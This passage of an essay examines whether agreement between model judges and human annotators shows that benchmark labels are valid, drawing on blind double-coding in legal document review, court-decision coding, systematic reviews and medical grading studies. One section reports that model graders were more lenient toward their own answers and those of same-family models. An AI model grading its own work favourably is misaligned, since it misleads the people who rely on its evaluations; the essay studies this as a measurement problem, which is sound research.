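Even the correlations can compare ratings of different properties. For SummEval, people rated the fluency of individual sentences from 1 to 5, with five news summaries side by side. One later study gave its judge a three-point scale and a new definition that included word choice and punctuation, and another gave its judge no definition. A high correlation would show that the two sets of ratings rise and fall together, but not that they measure the same property. Chehbouni and colleagues looked at commonly cited papers and did not count how often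 this happens.

### Could human labels pass?

A defender of agreement can reply that no label could meet all these demands, because every outside check needs a check of its own. The consultation survey has its biases, a second specialist might overrule the first, and no validated refusal benchmark exists to compare the others with. Human labels rarely come with such evidence either. Chehbouni and colleagues cite a review of twenty years of human evaluation of machine-written text, which found vague instructions and inconsistent definitions. The human raters of speed dates were misled by the same cue as ChatGPT. If builders accept human labels based on agreement, asking more of a model looks like a double standard, and a demand that nobody can meet gives them no guidance.

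This reply is a fair objection to anyone who holds models to a higher standard than people. But Liu and colleagues put both through the same blind comparison, and Batzdorfer and Santagiustina decline to rank the survey above the texts. Nakamura, Tan and Yean, whose results support replacing human annotators, also treat neither human nor model labels as final. The reply fails as a defence of agreement because, if there is no evidence that the human labels are valid, matching them does not show that a model's labels are valid.

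The demands are also less open-ended than the reply suggests, because they depend on what a builder claims. Stewart and colleagues recommend narrower claims for HarmBench, with separate scores for different behaviours. A builder who claims only that a response contains working code probably needs just a clear definition and some difficult contrasting items. Claiming that a score shows how safely a system will behave in use requires predictive evidence, which is much harder to get.

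Some checks require little money or time. Pita's study of AMALIA cost about 30 euros and took 90 minutes of human reading, although it reused existing human labels. A builder could also ask two experts to review a sample of items without seeing any labels. The sample could include items on which people and models already agree, since both can make the same errors. Experts may still disagree about a contested concept such as harmfulness, but the builder would at least learn which labels depend on a disputed definition.

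## What blind double-coding in law has shown

For decades, legal researchers have labelled large sets of court decisions and statutes by hand to study the law, and litigation teams have labelled companies' files to decide which ones the other side is entitled to see. Both groups have often had a second person label the same documents blind. Their records show how closely trained people agree under these conditions, and some also show why they disagree.

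### Coding court decisions and statutes

In legal content analysis, researchers read a set of judicial opinions and record the same features of each, such as who won and which arguments the judge relied on. Wright and Hall (2008), in *Systematic Content Analysis of Judicial Opinions*, compare this to how legal scholars have always read collections of cases for common threads. The coding can be very detailed, as in one study that recorded the presence or absence of 167 factors in each of 79 zoning disputes.

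Hall (2023), in *Coding Case Law for Public Health Law Evaluation*, describes a repeatable method for coding cases. Researchers first draft categories that fit their questions, then write a codebook, train coders and have several people separately code a pilot sample. Where the coders disagree, the researchers revise the instructions, retrain the coders and test again. They then apply the finished codebook to every case and run a final reliability test, in which at least two people independently code a sample. Hall recommends calculating a separate kappa for each variable, because an overall kappa can be high even when agreement is poor on the variable that matters most.

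Hall cautions that the usual ways of settling disagreements may improve the labels but do not show that they are reliable. A third coder's deciding vote may be as arbitrary as a single coder's label, and another expert might disagree with the lead researcher's decision. To test a panel's reliability, a researcher has to give a sample of the same cases to a different panel. Panda's plan to have a third person relabel TWIST's final key is a small version of this check.

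Hall warns that categories simple enough for student coders to apply consistently may be too crude to mean much. Young and Moody took a similar risk when they dropped their "mixed" and "unclear" categories.

*Mining Legal Arguments to Study Judicial Formalism* (2025) notes that many computational studies of legal text use only one annotator or don't report how well their annotators agreed. For this paper, research assistants judged whether the reasoning in each decision was formalistic overall, meaning roughly that it kept closely to the letter of the law. After training, they reached a kappa of 0.65. They agreed much more on which passages argued from earlier cases (alpha of about 0.95) than on which argued from legal principles and values (0.76 at most).

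### Reviewing documents for litigation

In American lawsuits and government investigations, a company may have to hand over every document that falls within a request. Lawyers call such documents "responsive" and have traditionally read each file to identify them. A large case can involve millions of files and hundreds of reviewers, so law firms and their clients have good reason to measure how consistent the reviewers are.

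Roitblat, Kershaw and Oot (2009), in *Document Categorization in Legal Electronic Discovery*, revisited a review of documents that the US Department of Justice had requested about Verizon's purchase of the telecommunications company MCI. In the original review, 225 lawyers spent about four months reviewing 1.6 million documents, at a cost of $13.6 million. About two years later, two teams of five experienced reviewers both labelled the same random sample of 5,000 documents without knowing the original decisions. Two commercial computer systems also classified the whole collection.

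The table compares these reviews. Roitblat and colleagues report the kappa between the two teams, and the other kappas follow from their counts.

| First review | Second review | Raw agreement | Kappa | Share of the first review's responsive documents that the second also marked responsive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Team A | 75.6% | 0.16 | 49% |
| Original | Team B | 72.0% | 0.15 | 54% |
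| Team A | Team B | 70.3% | 0.24 | 48% |
| Original | Teams A and B after adjudication | 79.8% | 0.20 | 44% |
| Original | System C | 83.2% | 0.25 | 46% |
| Original | System D | 83.6% | 0.29 | 53% |

Each team confirmed only about half of the documents that the original lawyers had marked responsive. The teams also applied a broader standard, marking 24% and 29% of the sample responsive, compared with 10% in the original review.

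Oot, then a senior litigator at Verizon, settled the teams' 1,487 disagreements without knowing the original decisions. Raw agreement with the original review rose to 79.8%, but this overstates how much adjudication helped, because the rise came mainly from the adjudicated set having fewer responsive documents. That set included only 216 of the 488 documents the original review had marked responsive, fewer than either team had found alone.

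Roitblat and colleagues concluded that the computer systems were a reasonable substitute for human review, since they agreed with the original lawyers at least as well as the two new teams did. Supporters of model annotators now make the same argument. Roitblat and colleagues also recognized one of its weaknesses, that a computer can agree more with people simply because it is more consistent than they are. They did not assume that the original review was correct. The systems met the standard of ordinary legal practice, but the two teams' results suggest that this standard was low.

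Barnett and Godjevac's *Faster, better, cheaper legal document review, pipe dream or reality?* describes a comparison with more reviewers, in which a company choosing a document-review provider had five providers and two law firms label the same documents. Each group had six to seventeen lawyers, who received about three hours of training on the case. They labelled each email and its attachments as one set, for a total of 12,130 sets. All seven groups agreed on only 43% of the sets (34% not responsive and 9% responsive). Pairs of groups agreed on 75% of sets on average, with kappas from 0.34 to 0.70. The company decided that neither law firm's labels were good enough to serve as an answer key, and it never picked a winner.

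The groups differed in strictness, since group D marked 23% of the sets responsive and group B marked 54%. Barnett and Godjevac conclude that relevance is a matter of degree and that each group drew the line in a different place. Some of their figures fit this well. B and D had the lowest kappa of any pair, but B agreed with D on about 93% of the sets that D marked responsive. The two groups may have had much the same idea of which documents were most relevant, and kappa alone can't distinguish a difference in strictness from carelessness.

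Differences in strictness cannot explain all of the disagreement, so some of it must come from different readings of the documents or from mistakes. If the groups had ranked the documents identically and differed only in their threshold for marking a set responsive, all seven would have agreed on 69% of the sets instead of 43%. Group G marked 40% of the sets responsive, far more than D, but did not mark about a third of those that D marked.

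### Arguable documents or plain mistakes

Grossman and Cormack (2011), in *Inconsistent Assessment of Responsiveness in E-Discovery*, tried to separate the two. They used records from the 2009 legal track of the Text Retrieval Conference, a research programme in which teams test search methods on the same documents. Law students and contract lawyers had labelled about 49,000 documents against seven mock requests. The teams could appeal any label to the senior lawyer who had defined what counted as responsive to that request. The teams appealed 2,976 labels, and the senior lawyers overturned 2,652.

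Grossman and Cormack expected most of the overturned labels to concern borderline documents. For each request, they took up to 50 documents that a senior lawyer had relabelled as responsive and up to 50 relabelled as non-responsive. One of the researchers read each document alongside the request and the written guidelines, and classified it as clearly responsive, clearly non-responsive or arguable, meaning that informed, reasonable people might disagree about it.

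They were surprised to find that the first reviewer had clearly been wrong in nearly 90% of cases. The senior lawyer had clearly been wrong in about 5%, and about another 5% were arguable. In one clear mistake, a contract lawyer rejected an email whose sender wrote "I'll be shredding 'till 11am", although the request covered the destruction of documents. For a request about fantasy football, a contract lawyer rejected an email asking a colleague to pay $80 in fantasy football dues. An arguable document for the same request was a joke that mentioned "manly Monday night Football" in passing.

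The senior lawyers were not fully consistent either. Grossman was the senior lawyer for one request. Cormack checked Grossman's decisions and thought nine were arguable and one was wrong. Grossman then relabelled those ten documents without seeing any earlier label, this time with the option of calling a document arguable. Grossman repeated the original decision on five, reversed it on three and called two arguable. On the hardest documents, an expert who judged the same document again was about as uncertain as a different expert.

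The 90% figure applies only to labels that a team had chosen to appeal and a senior lawyer had overturned. Teams had a reason to appeal the labels they were most likely to get changed, so obvious mistakes were probably overrepresented. The sample also left out the 11% of appeals that failed, some of which may have involved borderline documents. Grossman and Cormack describe the relabelling of the ten documents as blind but do not say this of the main classification, and both had taken part in the original exercise. Still, they had predicted the opposite result, and they published the documents so that others could check.

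Mistakes were also more common among the rarer "responsive" labels. The senior lawyers overturned 29% of these, but only 3% of the "non-responsive" labels. Grossman and Cormack estimate that the first reviewers were about 95% accurate overall, but that figure is high mainly because most documents were not responsive.

The study gives benchmark builders a reason not to assume that a disputed item is ambiguous. If they delete every item on which annotators disagree, they may lose clear items that one tired person misread. Reporting a range, as Nakamura, Tan and Yean suggest, can also exaggerate the uncertainty. If nine of the ten disputes in their example came from plain mistakes, a careful second reading would shrink the range from ten points to about one. Builders should have someone reread disputed items against the codebook before calling any of them ambiguous.

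This works only if the codebook contains an answer. For each request, the conference had a senior lawyer whose written guidelines decided what was responsive. Without such an authority, two careful people can each consistently apply a different rule. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two research assistants counted the arguments in 50 legal submissions and gave the same number for only one of them. One assistant had consistently grouped together points that the other counted separately, because the instructions did not define what counted as one argument. Neither had misread the submissions, which were not necessarily unclear.

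Lawyers may also change the definition of responsiveness on purpose. Roitblat and colleagues quote senior lawyers from the 2008 conference who say they define it more broadly or narrowly depending on the opponent and on the risk of handing a document over. A benchmark builder could similarly count more requests as unsafe when testing a chatbot meant for children. That would be a decision about the construct, and rereading the requests could not show that it was wrong.

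### A comparison of review tools that depended on the key

Differences between human reviewers can distort a comparison of AI systems. In June 2026 the law firm Redgrave reported that aiR, a generative AI tool from the company Relativity, had found 88% of the responsive documents in a set about the opioid industry, while an older machine-learning tool had found 64%. The answer key was one expert's labels for a random sample of 1,000 documents.

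Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed the data and found that the two tools had been scored differently. A document that the older tool selected counted only if junior lawyers had also marked it responsive. Those lawyers had rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered responsive, so the older tool could not have scored above about 66%. With the junior lawyers' filter applied to both tools, the older one found 64% and aiR 59.5%. Without the filter, the older tool found 97% and aiR 88%, but the older tool would then have given people many more documents to review. Most of the reported gap came from disagreement between the junior lawyers and the expert.

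Cormack and Grossman measured agreement by overlap, which leaves out documents that neither reviewer marked responsive. Overlap with the expert was 0.32 for the junior lawyers. For aiR, it was 0.28 when its "marginal" documents were counted as responsive and 0.42 when they were not. In an earlier study, an archivist who judged the same documents at different times had overlaps of 0.60 to 0.81 with his previous judgments. A single expert's labels would be an imperfect answer key, but a much more consistent one than labels from two reviewers with different ideas of what is responsive.

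Cormack and Grossman now stress that two reviews can disagree without either being unreasonable, a different emphasis from their 2011 study. The two positions are compatible, because the senior lawyers in 2011 had written guidelines for the first reviewers, while the expert and the junior lawyers in 2026 seem to have understood the request differently. The newer data also contain some evidence of plain mistakes. A simple classifier trained on 2,000 of the junior lawyers' labels had an overlap of 0.36 with the expert, slightly higher than the junior lawyers' own overlap. One likely reason is that the classifier learned the lawyers' general standard without copying their occasional slips.

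### Models compared with legal coders

Several recent studies report agreement for both models and legally trained people. In *Jurisdiction as Structural Barrier*, Brackin (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash sort sections of 123 companies' privacy policies into 14 categories, such as data sales and automated decisions. Brackin reports a Fleiss's kappa of 0.858 among the three models. Three law students had separately labelled OPP-115, an older collection of 115 privacy policies, using a shared codebook. Their kappas averaged 0.71 and ranged from 0.49 for the most ambiguous categories to 0.91.

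Brackin warns against treating agreement among the models as equivalent to agreement among the law students. The students each used their own legal judgment, while the models all followed one prompt, which Brackin had revised while working through the same 123 policies and settling about 280 disputes. The models' agreement therefore shows that the prompt was clear and the task manageable, not that three experts would have reached the same conclusions. The models probably also share much of their training data, so they may misread legal text in similar ways.

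The kappa of 0.858 also seems slightly too high. Pairs of models agreed on 85.1% of sections on average, and kappa cannot be higher than raw agreement on the same items. With 14 categories, it could be at most about 0.84. Either Brackin calculated kappa on a different set of sections or the figure contains an error. The models would still have agreed well with a corrected kappa, but it is useful to check a published kappa against the raw agreement reported with it.

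A more useful test compared labels from Brackin's prompt with the law students' own labels. On 3,726 sections of OPP-115, the kappa with the students' majority label was 0.629. Accuracy was 81.3% where all three students had agreed and 57.7% where they had not. Brackin takes this as a sign that the sections people find difficult are also difficult for the method. But by the students' standard, nearly one label in five was wrong even where all three had agreed. OPP-115 also dates from 2016, before newer privacy laws led Brackin to add categories such as data sales, so it can't be used to validate those categories, which matter most to the study's argument.

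*Credible, Not Always Correct* (Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) examines how Reddit users respond to posts about legal advice from AI. Gemini 2.5 Flash sorted 4,993 replies into ten types, such as supportive, sceptical or dismissive. Two doctoral researchers in law separately labelled 89 of the replies and reached a kappa of 0.66 with each other. The model appears to have done better than the researchers, with a kappa of 0.74 against their adjudicated labels.

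However, the final, adjudicated labels came partly from the researchers' own labels, so each researcher would also match the final labels better than the researchers matched each other. If each researcher's label prevailed equally often in adjudication, their kappas with the final labels would average about 0.83. By that standard, the model did somewhat worse than either researcher. The researchers found it much harder to code which kinds of risk each post described, such as invented citations or overreliance on AI, and their overlap averaged only 0.36.

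Grading legal reasoning is a different task, because the judge can compare an answer with a model solution. *LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark built from 340 law exams at the University of Zurich. Three legal experts independently graded the same 50 answers from 0 to 10. Their scores differed by about two points on average, with an average correlation of 0.70 but a weighted kappa of 0.49. Weighted kappa counts differences in strictness as disagreement, whereas correlation ignores them, so an expert who always gave two points less than a colleague would still correlate perfectly with them.

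The model judge took the lowest of three scores, from GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3, all of which newer models have since overtaken. It passed the alternative annotator test with no allowance for its lower cost, a much stricter condition than the test's designers suggest for comparisons with experts. Fan and colleagues compared the judge with each expert in turn, and on 34 to 37 of the 50 answers the judge's score was closer than that expert's to the average of the other two experts' scores.

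This is good evidence that the judge can replace one of these graders, but Fan and colleagues tried several judges on the same 50 answers, which may make the one they chose look better than it is. They had also refined the grading prompt until two legally trained colleagues were satisfied with the results. In a further analysis with four individual models, the models differed most from people on answers where the experts disagreed with one another. A builder most needs a dependable grade on those answers, but the experts' average is also least dependable there.

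Studies of court opinions have found similar agreement when the categories are fairly concrete. In *LAMUS* (2026), Llama 3 70B labelled sentences in US court opinions by their role in the legal argument. Two people agreed on 87.3% of the sentences in a sample (kappa 0.85). The model agreed with one of them on 90.5% and with the other on 87.8%. It could have agreed slightly more with each person than they did with each other because it labelled more consistently.

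For statutes, the best available answer key may come from a single team. Every year, lawyers at the US Department of Labor spend about six months updating tables that compare unemployment insurance laws across the states. In *AI for Statutory Simplification*, Hariri and Ho (2025) turned these tables into 3,700 questions. The best of five models, Gemini 1.5 Flash, answered 68% correctly, but all five are now out of date. The tables reflect a great deal of expert work, but they cannot show how often a second team would have made the same entries.

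One mistake that Hariri and Ho describe shows why a second opinion would help. Colorado and federal law both define an employer partly as someone who employed a person on 20 days, each in a different week. Gemini gave the threshold as 20 days for Colorado and 20 weeks for the federal law. Hariri and Ho count the federal answer as wrong, but the department's own table lists the federal rule as "20 Weeks". Either description could be defended, but the model described two nearly identical rules inconsistently.

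The weakest results come from ratings of quality. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three people assessed legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. They agreed 97% of the time on whether each step of the reasoning was present, but kappa was only 0.14 because nearly every step was present. When they rated how thoroughly each step was carried out, alpha was 0.09. Thoroughness ratings from three model judges correlated weakly with the human consensus, at 0.16 for Claude Opus 4.7, 0.24 for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 0.33 for GPT-5.5.

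The human ratings are too unreliable to show whether the model judges are poor at assessing legal reasoning. With an alpha of 0.09 among the people, even a perfect judge could be expected to reach a correlation of only about 0.5 with the average of three people's ratings. The model judges agreed with one another more than the people did, with an alpha of 0.41. They may have recognised real differences in thoroughness that the people rated inconsistently, or they may have shared a preference that has little to do with good legal reasoning. Deciding between these explanations would require more reliable human ratings.

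## What blind double-coding in medicine has shown

Medicine relies on second readers because one person often misses things, and a missed tumour or study can do harm. The second reader works independently, since someone who knows the first reader's answer may simply accept it. The practice takes three main forms. Researchers who summarise the evidence on a treatment have two people select the studies. In some hospitals and screening programmes, two specialists read the same scan or tissue sample. In many clinical trials, doctors judge patients' outcomes without knowing who received which treatment. Later evidence sometimes shows whether a medical judgment was right, an advantage that lawyers reviewing documents mostly lack.

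### Selecting studies for systematic reviews

A systematic review gathers every study that meets stated criteria, such as all randomised trials of a particular drug. The database search can return thousands of citations, most of them irrelevant. Two people separately read each title and abstract and vote to keep or drop the study, and then two people read the full text of the remaining studies. A single reviewer can miss up to 13% of the relevant studies, while two reviewers who discuss their disagreements can miss up to 3%.

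Hanegraaf, Wondimu and colleagues (2024), in *Inter-reviewer reliability of human literature reviewing*, collected kappas from published reviews of randomised trials. The average was 0.82 for screening abstracts, 0.77 for screening full texts and 0.88 for extracting data. These averages come from only 12, 14 and 16 reviews, and Hanegraaf and colleagues note that reviewers seldom report their reliability. Teams with poor kappas have little reason to publish them, so the averages are probably too high for the field as a whole. Hanegraaf and colleagues suggest using the averages as a minimum for machine-assisted reviews, but many human teams might not meet that minimum themselves.

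Wang, Nayfeh and colleagues (2020), in *Error rates of human reviewers during abstract screening in systematic reviews*, avoided this bias by using the complete records of 25 reviews from one American centre. The records contain 329,332 decisions by 86 reviewers on 139,467 citations. They counted a reviewer's decision at the abstract stage as an error if it differed from the final list of included studies. The error rate averaged 10.76% and ranged from 5.76% in haematology to 21.11% in primary care.

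This definition counts some cautious decisions as errors. When an abstract leaves out a crucial detail, a sensible reviewer keeps the study and checks the full text, but the decision counts as wrong if the full text rules the study out. One vote was enough to keep a study, so every study on the final list had at most one vote against it. Those studies made up 5.48% of citations, so wrong exclusions can account for at most 2.74 of the 10.76 percentage points of error. Roughly three quarters of the errors, or more, were therefore decisions to keep studies that the team later dropped.

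The averages also imply that both reviewers voted to keep at least 3% of all citations that were later ruled out on full text. In those cases the reviewers agreed and, by this definition, were both wrong. But if both reviewers drop a relevant study, nobody looks at it again, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not count such cases. Similarly, an unsafe request that every annotator labels safe would go unnoticed.

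Wang and colleagues conclude that a tool with an error rate similar to a human's could serve as one of the two reviewers. This is more cautious than replacing both, because the human reviewer can still include a study that the tool wrongly excludes.

*Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao et al., 2025) tested otto-SR, a tool that screens studies, extracts their data and assesses their risk of bias. According to UBC Wiki, it used GPT-4.1 for screening and o3-mini for extraction, both of which newer models have surpassed. On 32,357 citations from five reviews, otto-SR kept 96.7% of the studies that the original reviewers had included, while graduate-level researchers kept 81.7%. It correctly rejected 97.9% of irrelevant studies, and the researchers 98.1%. In data extraction, otto-SR was 93.1% accurate and the researchers 79.7%.

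The answer key for extraction came from blinded adjudication of the original reviews' data, which is better than assuming that the original reviewers were right. For screening, however, the key was the original decisions, and a later part of the study suggests that such decisions can miss eligible studies. When Cao and colleagues used otto-SR to reproduce and update 12 Cochrane reviews, it found 114 eligible studies, compared with 64 in the original reviews, although some of the additional studies may have been published after the original reviews. The new data made the results of two reviews statistically significant and removed significance from a third.

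Two people checked every discrepancy between otto-SR and the original reviews. This is a sound way to settle disputes, but it would miss any study that both otto-SR and the original reviews wrongly rejected. The risk-of-bias results are harder to interpret because agreement, which reached 0.98 on one scale, was measured with Gwet's AC2. Like AC1, of which it is a version for ordered ratings, AC2 can stay high when one rating dominates.

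Older models had already outperformed people at finding relevant abstracts. *High-performance automated abstract screening with large language model ensembles* tested six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 800 citations from Cochrane reviews. The best model found every relevant study, while the best human researcher found 77.5% of them. A model could find every relevant study by keeping everything, so precision, the share of kept studies that are relevant, matters too. The highest precision was 92.7% for a model and 91.1% for a person. But the test set was balanced, and precision would be lower in a real search, where irrelevant studies far outnumber relevant ones.

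### Reading scans and tissue

In 2015, Joann Elmore and colleagues compared individual pathologists' readings of breast biopsies with an expert panel's diagnoses. According to *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), the pathologists matched the panel 75.3% of the time overall. For atypia, which means abnormal cells that are not cancer, they matched it only 48% of the time. In a later study by Sara Jackson and colleagues, pathologists read the same biopsies twice, and their second reading of atypia matched their first only 53% of the time, hardly more often than pathologists had matched the panel. Much of the disagreement on these biopsies probably comes from each reader's own uncertainty rather than settled differences of opinion between readers.

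An expert panel's diagnosis is an opinion, but further evidence can sometimes show that it is wrong. Suppose two radiologists both read a mammogram as normal and the patient develops breast cancer a few months later. The hospital can check whether a tumour was already visible on the scan. If the radiologists had called the scan suspicious, a biopsy could have shown whether they were right.

These checks are imperfect. A tumour may have started growing after the scan, and treatment may prevent the illness that would have confirmed a diagnosis. Doctors also rarely biopsy a patient whom both readers have cleared, so they may discover a shared mistake only if the patient becomes ill. Most benchmark labels lack even an imperfect check of this kind; for example, nobody learns later whether a request labelled "unsafe" would have led to harm.

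Psychiatry is a closer comparison, because no biopsy can confirm depression. In field trials of DSM-5, the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, reliability for 23 diagnoses ranged from very good (a kappa of 0.60 to 0.79) to unacceptable (below 0.20), according to Borgohain and Mariathas. Kappa for major depression was 0.28, even though the clinicians had structured criteria. Without an outside check, statisticians can try to estimate each doctor's error rate from the pattern of disagreements, as A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene did in 1979.

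### Judging outcomes without knowing the treatment

In many clinical trials, a committee decides whether a patient's illness meets the trial's definition of, for example, a heart attack. Trial staff first remove any mention of the treatment from the medical records. Two committee members often judge each case separately, and a third member or the full committee settles disagreements.

Hiding which drug a patient took gives the committee less opportunity to make the one-sided errors that distorted Yang and Wang's simulated antibiotic study, but it does not make the committee more accurate. The committee can still make random errors, and these may be common, since a review by Schmid and colleagues, cited by Borgohain and Mariathas, puts disagreement between radiologists at about 30% to 40% across specialties and sets of criteria.

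Benchmark builders can use the same precaution by hiding the name of the AI system that wrote a response. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026), two board-certified clinicians judged whether 75 changed answers to medical questions were harmful, without knowing which system wrote them. One marked 13 as harmful and the other marked 25, with a kappa of 0.39. Both marked ten of the same answers, so they largely agreed about the worst ones but used different thresholds for harm, much like the law firms that Barnett and Godjevac compared. Hiding the system's name prevents favouritism, but clinicians can still disagree about how much risk counts as harm.

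*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) also blinded its reviewers to one another and to the automated grader. Three senior physicians who had not helped write the grading criteria judged the same 159 responses, and their majority vote was the reference standard for testing the grader.

### Physicians and models grading chatbots

Model judges initially agreed with health professionals less than the professionals agreed with one another. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (2024), dietetics specialists agreed with a model's overall preferences 64% of the time and with each other 75% of the time. For mental health specialists, the figures were 60% and 72%.

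OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, gave a more favourable result. It uses GPT-4.1 to grade chatbots' answers to health questions against written criteria. To test this grading, 186 physicians made 60,896 decisions about whether a response met a criterion, usually with two physicians per case. Agreement ranged from 55% to 75%, both between physicians and between physicians and models.

The physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Since they judged criteria to be met 77% of the time, they would have disagreed on about 35% by chance, so kappa is a little below 0.4. A model that agrees with physicians as often as they agree with each other therefore meets only a modest standard.

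Borgohain and Mariathas found that consistent differences between physicians, such as some being stricter, explained only 2.4% of the variation in labels, while differences between criteria explained 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance. Physicians had separately tagged some prompts according to whether they lacked information or involved real medical uncertainty. Disagreement was 28.0% where information was missing or the wording was ambiguous, 13.4% where only the medicine was uncertain, and 13.2% where neither applied.

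A benchmark builder could therefore reduce some disagreement by putting more information in the prompt. The benefit might be small, because the tags explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. No physician graded the same case twice, so Borgohain and Mariathas could not tell how often physicians would have contradicted themselves.

A newer judge, Gemma-4-31B, has produced similar results on the same physician labels, with an F1 of 0.698 compared with 0.672 for the physicians (*MeditronFO*, 2026). Despite this similar agreement with physicians, the benchmark scores differed. When *MeditronFO* regraded gpt-oss-120b, the model scored 6.4 points lower on one part of HealthBench than OpenAI had reported using GPT-4.1 as the grader, but higher on the full benchmark and the hardest questions. *MeditronFO* attributes the difference to the grader and declines to compare its scores with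 published ones.

The choice of human baseline can make a model look closer to physician performance than it is. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, two physicians labelled the same 911 items and agreed on 75.6% of them (kappa 0.512, F1 0.756). The paper used that F1 as a reference line for model graders, but it compared the models with the adjudicated labels, against which the physicians scored F1s of 0.858 and 0.898. A model could therefore reach the reference line and still be at least ten points behind both physicians. Part of that gap is unavoidable, because the physicians' labels helped to determine the adjudicated ones.

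Comparing a model with a second human panel can set an equally low standard. In *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (2026), a jury of models scored other models' diagnoses. Its scores for the main diagnosis correlated at 0.68 with those of the original expert panels, compared with 0.40 for second human panels. For safety, the correlations were 0.52 and 0.29. The second panels rescored only 30 cases, so their results give at best a rough idea of how well experts can agree.

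### Models grading medical exam answers

*Clinician-Level Agreement Without Clinical Caution* (Philipp, Fassbender and colleagues, 2026) used a fairer baseline. Five models each answered 3,800 fill-in-the-blank questions from flashcards for German medical students. Ten physicians and nine models, all shown a reference answer, then marked the answers correct or incorrect, or abstained. All ten physicians marked the same 200 question sets, and two or three physicians usually marked each of the others.

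Philipp and colleagues compared each of ten physicians with the consensus of the other nine and found an average kappa of 0.71. Gemini 3 Flash reached 0.69 with the physicians' consensus (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.75), so the study does not establish whether it is as good as a physician or worse. The average kappa between pairs of physicians was only 0.61, but this is too low a standard for a model scored against the consensus, because a consensus is more stable than one person's labels and therefore easier to match. GPT-5.4 Mini, at 0.62, would have equalled the physicians by the pairwise standard but fell short of the 0.71 they reached with the consensus.

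The study also found that four of the five models that graded their own answers were more lenient than models from other families grading the same answers, by 8 to 16 percentage points. The fifth, Qwen3-4B, graded its own answers more strictly. In five of six comparisons, models were also more lenient towards another model from their own family. For example, GPT-5.4 Mini gave GPT-5 Nano a 6.6-point advantage.

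These figures do not clearly show favouritism. A model that grades every answer leniently would also grade its own leniently, and the calculation does not subtract this general leniency. Gemma 3 4B had the largest bias towards its own answers but also agreed least with the physicians, so it may have been a poor grader. Either explanation would raise the model's own score, which is a reason not to have a model grade itself.

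The instructions told graders to abstain if they lacked the expertise to judge an answer. The typical physician abstained on 2.7% of answers to the easiest questions and 13.7% of answers to the hardest. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, the two models closest to the physicians, never abstained. The kappas leave out abstentions, so physicians could avoid answers they felt unable to judge, while these two models judged every answer. But a benchmark builder who relies on abstentions to find doubtful labels would find none using either model.

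Philipp and colleagues caution that a model that rarely abstains may still recognise uncertainty without using the option to abstain. They tested mostly small or inexpensive models, generally with reasoning switched off or kept low. Larger models with more time to reason might abstain more often.

*Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (Lasik, Pokrywka and colleagues, 2026) turned multiple-choice questions into open-ended ones and used DeepSeek-V4-Pro to grade the answers. Medical experts also graded a sample, with the official answer in view. The kappa between the experts and the model was 0.649 on 743 usable answers.

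The experts accepted 220 of the answers and the model accepted 270. These totals and the kappa imply about 116 disagreements. In roughly 83 of them, the model accepted an answer that an expert had rejected, and in the other 33 it rejected an answer that an expert had accepted. The model's labels would therefore overstate how well the tested systems had done.

A senior physician reviewed 74 disagreements and found some recurring causes. Some answers contained the expected information but added something false. Others used nonexistent medical terms, such as hybrids of Polish and English. Lasik and colleagues conclude that the model gave too much weight to overlap with the official answer and often missed errors elsewhere in the response. Giving a judge the reference answer can thus make it more likely to miss errors in the rest of the text.

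The experts' kappa with one another was 0.921, but this can't be fairly compared with 0.649. It comes from only 15 control questions that all the experts marked, and Lasik and colleagues calculated it after removing one expert as an outlier. Removing the person who disagrees most usually raises agreement, whether or not that person was wrong.

### When the errors are harder to see

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews 134 studies from January 2023 to February 2026. In the ten studies whose kappas it compares, agreement between LLM judges and experts ranged from 0.59 to 0.88, with a median of 0.78. GPT-4o was the most common judge, so many of the findings concern an outdated model. Agreement also depends on how researchers combine the experts' labels. One judge agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority only 51%.

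Agreement can vary just as much within a single study. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) tested language-model judges on chatbots' replies to users showing signs of psychosis. The overall kappa with the human consensus was 0.75 for a Gemini model, 0.68 for a Qwen model and 0.56 for a Kimi model. Kappa for individual criteria, such as whether a reply validated a delusion or failed to refer the user for help, ranged from 0.34 to 1.00. This supports Hall's advice to report a separate kappa for each variable.

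Li and colleagues also describe a judge whose kappa was 0.78 for unaltered medical concepts but 0.24 for altered ones. Their description differs from the original study, *A Patient Simulation Framework for Risk Assessment of Conversational Healthcare AI* (Shawon, Irbaz and colleagues, 2026), in which a model played patients seeking advice about antidepressants. Claude Opus 4.6, a nurse and a psychology graduate checked whether each simulated patient described their medical history accurately.

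The simulated patients rarely made mistakes, so an annotator could have reached high agreement by marking everything as accurate. Shawon and colleagues therefore planted errors by replacing 292 concepts with similar ones, such as "hypertension" with "prehypertension".

| Concepts | Number | Kappa between the two people | Kappa between people and Claude Opus 4.6 | F1 between people and Claude Opus 4.6 |
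|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,786 | 0.73 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| Altered only | 292 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.77 |

The kappa of 0.78 covers all 1,786 concepts, including the altered ones. It would probably have been lower without them, because almost every label would have been "accurate". The people's agreement with each other fell almost as much as their agreement with the model, so the drop shows that subtle errors were difficult for everyone and is not evidence of a weakness specific to models.

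Shawon and colleagues recommend using the judge for large-scale screening and having people review the difficult cases. But the two people also struggled with those cases, so adding another reviewer with similar training may not help much. The planted errors are a better test than agreement because the researchers knew which concepts they had changed and could check people and models against a known answer, much as a biopsy can check a radiologist's reading.

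## Comparing agreement with an answer key to human double-coding

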